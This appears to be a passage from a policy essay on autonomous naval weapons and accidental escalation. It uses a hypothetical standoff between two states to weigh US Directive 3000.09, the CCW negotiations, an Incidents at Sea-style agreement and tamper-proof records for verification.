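| Averna's loss from being struck first | Threshold | Averna's choice when *p* is 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (the delay costs nothing) | 0.30 | Waits |
| 120 | 0.25 | Waits, narrowly |
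| 150 | 0.20 | Attacks |

The rule keeps the peace in this example as long as the delay adds less than about 28 to the loss. A navy can reduce the added loss by keeping its valuable ships farther back, so that losing a few boats in the first minute would not decide the war.

A navy can also waive human approval for the targets against which delay is most dangerous. A fast missile that a ship first detects ten miles away may arrive in less than half a minute, too soon to consult anyone. A patrol craft travelling at 30 knots takes 20 minutes to cover the same distance. The navy could therefore leave missile defence automatic and require approval before a boat fires at a ship, an aircraft or another boat. This arrangement still depends on the software distinguishing aircraft from missiles, which a Patriot battery failed to do in 2003.

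The boats could also halt automatically, as trading does when a stock exchange's circuit breaker trips. With multipliers of 1.2 and 1.1, a disturbance grows fourfold in five rounds, far less than the hundredfold growth that led the boats to fire. If both boats turned away at fourfold growth and stayed away until a person released them, the spiral would end after two and a half seconds. An admiral would object that Brell's boats might chase hers as they retreated. Her boats could keep their missile defences on while turning away, but in a crisis she might have to accept losing a few of them.

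The largest armed forces are moving towards greater speed. Announcing a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. An article in War on the Rocks calls autonomous weapons increasingly critical to the United States as it prepares for a possible war in the Indo-Pacific, where it may not have reliable communications. Both arguments are about winning a war, so a rule that applied only until fighting began would preserve most of the advantage they describe. But the navy would have to lift the rule at the right moment, and an attacker would try to strike before it did.

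### What the American rules require

The US Department of Defense sets out unusually detailed public rules on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The 2023 edition bans no type of autonomous weapon. It aims to make "unintended engagements" less likely and less harmful, which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. It adds that reducing this risk does not mean never attacking.

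The definition clearly covers a boat that sinks a trawler, but less clearly covers escalation between two navies' boats. If Averna followed the American rules and had authorized its boats to fire on attackers, and a Brellian boat really did attack after ten rounds of mutual provocation, the Avernan boat would have fired at the kind of target its commander had in mind. The engagement might therefore count as intended, even though nobody wanted the battle.

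Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before the Pentagon starts formal development, and three must give approval again before the weapons enter service. They have to verify, among other things, that the design limits attacks to the time and area the commander intends. Testing must show that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and must include an analysis of unanticipated emergent behaviour. Engineers must also be able to reprogram the weapon quickly if it does something unintended. The requirements are sensible, but American testers, like Averna's, have to guess how a rival's secret software behaves.

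Some defensive weapons are exempt from this senior review, as long as an operator supervises them and they attack only objects. The exemption covers weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, and weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. An uncrewed boat that can shoot back at another boat could therefore qualify. The Pentagon presumably considers self-defence the less worrying use of autonomy, which makes sense if the main concern is civilian deaths, but not if it is an accidental battle in a crisis. Supervision makes the exemption safer only while the operator's communications link works.

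The Department of Defense's 2012 directive prohibited semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing new targets after losing contact. The 2023 edition omits this rule and has no separate rule for lost communications. A weapon built to choose new targets after losing contact would now seem to have an autonomous mode, so it would need senior officials' approval rather than being prohibited outright. Operators must have clear procedures for deactivating a weapon, but the directive does not require those procedures to work when the link is down.

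The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and a crisis could easily create such a need. The 2026 defense act requires notification of these waivers, as recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. This would help Congress follow what the Pentagon is doing, but Brell would learn nothing from it.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, last updated in January 2023, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Small Wars Journal (2026) lists a 90-day deadline, followed by yearly reviews to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. The memorandum also calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The deadline passed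 in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new edition.

In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new edition sped up deployment, shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also worried about the "compressed" timetable. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them.

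Unlike treaties, national rules do not require a government to trust anyone else. If Averna programs its boats to respond weakly, its risk of an accidental war falls even if Brell does nothing. But a government can also change its rules whenever it likes, so a rival will not rely on them much.

### Promises without a treaty

In 2023 the United States tried to spread some of its rules through a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy. Governments that endorse it commit to safeguards against failures in military AI, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The Pentagon's AI principles contain nearly the same words. By the end of 2024 more than 50 governments had endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China had not.

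The declaration is not legally binding, and it contains no provision for inspections and no procedure for deactivating a weapon that a government cannot reach. In a crisis, a government's endorsement shows that it once accepted the principle of an off switch, but does not prove that its boats have a working one.

The United States' commitment to the declaration is now uncertain, because it has since refused to sign a similar document. That document, *Pathways to Action*, came from the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held in Spain in February 2026. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed it. China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those that refused. More than 60 countries, including the United States, had signed the second summit's document in 2024. China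 had endorsed the declaration from the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023, but not the second summit's document.

Hiebert wants middle powers to keep working on a code of conduct so that one exists when the military powers come to see its value. He also quotes Horowitz, who warned in February 2026 that international talks risked becoming disconnected from what armed forces were doing. Both points seem right. A code that rivals refuse to sign in peacetime will not restrain them in their next crisis, but having a text ready may be useful after a frightening accident. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

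### Rules for encounters at sea

The United States and the Soviet Union also made rules for their warships after years of collisions and mock attacks. Their Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 told captains how to behave near each other, without limiting how many ships either side could have or where they could sail. Captains had to keep well clear to avoid collisions and use agreed signals to announce their manoeuvres. They could not simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at the other side's ships, and pilots could not make mock attacks on ships. Each side promised several days' warning of dangerous exercises. Naval attachés exchanged information about incidents, and officers from the two navies met every year to go over complaints.

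The agreement worked partly because neither navy had to reveal secrets or give up weapons, and both had an interest in avoiding collisions. Incidents became less frequent but did not stop. The rules were better at preventing accidents than at restraining a government that wanted a confrontation. In February 1988, for example, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea during a dispute over the right to pass through Soviet territorial waters.

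In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 agreement. This approach suits hidden software well because the rules cover what a boat does, which the other side can see, and not how its program works. It would weaken premise 2 by narrowing the range of behaviour each side has to expect, and premise 4 by giving both governments something specific to discuss if a boat broke a rule.

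A new agreement would have to be more exact than the 1972 one, which sets no minimum distance. Experienced captains can work out what "well clear" means in fog or a narrow channel, but software needs a number or some other test. Suppose Averna's programmers interpret the phrase as 500 metres and Brell's as 300. A Brellian boat 400 metres from one of Averna's would be following the rule according to its own program but breaking it according to Averna's. If the two navies had agreed on 500 metres, neither boat would have had a reason to react.

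A precise firing rule is safer than leaving Brell to discover the firing distance by experiment, even though Brell would know exactly how far it could go. Its boats could spend all day 501 metres from an admiral's boats, just outside their firing distance, which would be annoying but fairly safe. The admiral would lose some of the deterrent effect of unpredictability, but that effect was doubtful anyway if her boats could also fire when Brell had done nothing.

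Agreements on encounters help little once shooting has started, because an autonomous boat can break a rule and sink a ship in the same second. Governments then need to talk. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI. If the two armed forces can use the channel, it could shorten the time between an accident and the first explanation of it. It would not make the explanation more believable, and it would work only if the other side answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. No one died in that incident, so a clash that killed sailors would be a harder test.

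### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restrict the rest. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes that the remaining weapons be allowed to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning, because it may be a lawful target then but not in the afternoon, and a machine may not detect the difference.

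The proposal aims to protect civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers, so parts of it would make little difference in the strait. Averna's boats target warships, which are military by nature, and not individual people, although people may be aboard the vessels they hit. The ban on unpredictable weapons relates much more closely to premise 2.

The effect of a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons would depend on what "unpredictable" means. If it means that nobody can foresee the course of an encounter, the ban would cover any autonomous weapon that reacts to a rival's secret software, and the military powers would never accept it. If it means that nobody can foresee the worst the weapon could do, Averna could comply by keeping its boats in a small area with four rounds each. This narrower ban would allow many more weapons, but it would give navies a reason to set limits that keep accidents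 small.

### What the government experts agreed

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a set of "elements" for a possible agreement. Nearly 130 countries were involved, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

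The elements grew out of a draft that the experts had been revising since 2024. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dealt with all three of the issues that matter most for a crisis:

| Issue | December 2025 draft | Force of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | No use of weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require | Prohibition |
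| Duration | Limits on how long a weapon operates, along with its targets, area and number of attacks | "Should" |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation by people, a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself, or both | "Should" |

The draft also recommended that a weapon not be able to change the main terms of its mission without human involvement, for instance by learning during the operation. This would rule out some of the more alarming swarm behaviour that Klare imagines.

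The wording on deactivation leaves governments a good deal of choice. A boat with a six-hour timer and no radio would comply because the timer eventually disables it, but no one could stop it before then. The 1907 rule for drifting mines was stricter in one way, since it set a one-hour limit. The draft has no rule for two autonomous weapons that react to each other, and no separate rule for lost contact.

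By July 2026 the text also required a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and attacking targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, and called for testing in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC urged governments to keep these paragraphs but regretted the removal of the restriction to objects that are military by nature.

The text changed again in the final week of talks. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The earlier drafts may therefore not match the adopted wording on duration and deactivation. In the same session, the group's Dutch chair said the text the experts had adopted included a requirement for human judgement and control,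 and risk-reduction measures that depend on people being able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances.

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained shortly before the group adopted the text that its definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, not on what its designers intended. A boat that can switch between semi-autonomous and autonomous modes would therefore count as an autonomous weapon, and Averna could not escape the rules by calling the autonomous mode a backup.

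Turkey joined the consensus but put several reservations on record. It does not regard the text as creating new legal obligations or requiring constant human control. It reads one paragraph as allowing weapons to act on their own within limits that a person has authorized, including to protect themselves. If other governments read the text the same way, it will do little to prevent two autonomous boats from starting a battle when each classifies the other as a threat and fires to protect itself.

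### What the November conference decided

The experts' text went to a conference of the convention's members in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Treaty supporters wanted the conference to start negotiations at once. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol in their joint statement, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026).

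They did not succeed, and early on 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument and recommend what legal form it should take. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". Anews reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity.

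Russia had said in September that it accepted that people should control such weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It saw no convincing case for new prohibitions and thought that autonomous weapons could help armed forces to comply with the laws of war. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reported that Russia had obstructed tougher limits in November by dragging out the talks. The United States also opposed binding rules. China was less definite, calling in September for a new mandate that everyone could accept.

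Most governments want a treaty, although the counts measure different things. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. The coalition put support for a treaty at the November conference at more than 95 states. In October, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly. A majority cannot decide the matter in Geneva, because the convention works by consensus and a single government can block a proposal.

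Anews notes that Stop Killer Robots has suggested moving the negotiations to the General Assembly, where no government has a veto. States went around the convention in 1997, when they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty that the United States, Russia and China never joined. That treaty still protected many civilians, because each country that gave up its mines made its own fields safer. A treaty that only some states join would do less to prevent an accidental war, because such a war involves two sides. If Averna joins and Brell does not, Averna's boats will be more predictable but will still meet Brell's boats, which the treaty does not bind.

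The talks also address only part of the danger. Their new mandate concerns how to apply the laws of war, which govern how armed forces fight. If two countries are already at war, sinking an enemy warship is usually lawful, and an autonomous boat that does so may break no rule on civilians. In a crisis, the same attack could start a war. Limits on area, duration and targets would reduce this danger too, but the governments negotiating them are thinking mainly about protecting civilians, and might accept a limit that does nothing to prevent a clash between two fleets at sea.

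### Checking what the software does

Arms control treaties usually limit things that inspectors can count, such as missile silos, which are large, stay in one place and take months to build. Limits on software are harder to verify because the owner can change the program minutes after the inspectors leave. Governments are also unlikely to let inspectors see the program. One of Turkey's recorded reservations was that nothing in the experts' report requires states to share source code or training data.

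One way to avoid this problem is to limit the hardware instead. If Averna and Brell agree on twenty boats each, with four rounds per boat, inspectors can count the boats in port and check their magazines. Whatever the software did, neither fleet could then fire more than 80 rounds before returning to port. Each side could also check, by watching the other's boats, whether they respected an agreed zone or minimum distance. None of these checks would show whether a person had approved a shot.

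The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed tamper-proof records in 2013. Each weapon would store what its sensors detected, what any operator decided and when. The owner would keep the record secret but deposit a digital fingerprint of it with an international body. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a standard formula calculates from the whole record. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but changing even one letter of the record produces a completely different fingerprint. With a common formula, the chance that an altered record would match by luck is about one in 10⁷⁷.

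If Brell later claimed that Averna had ordered an attack, Averna could release the record and anyone could compare it with the fingerprint. In the earlier example, Averna's withdrawal and records left Brell's ministers about 32 per cent sure that Averna had ordered the attack, assuming that 30 per cent of attackers could produce convincing records. If fingerprints made forgery harder and only 10 per cent of attackers could produce such records, the estimate would fall to about 14 per cent. Brell would then hold back even if its threshold for going to war were 30 per cent.

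The fingerprint proves only that nobody changed the record after it was deposited. A government that planned an attack could feed false data into the boat beforehand, or have an officer press an approval button that did nothing. Brell would also have to trust a recorder that Averna had built, unless the two sides designed it together or let a third country design it.

The check also comes after the event, so it cannot stop a clash, though a government that expects its records to be examined has a reason to follow the rules. It fails when a boat has no link, which is the case where Brell would most want an answer. The boat cannot deposit a fingerprint until contact returns, and if it sinks first, the record may be lost.
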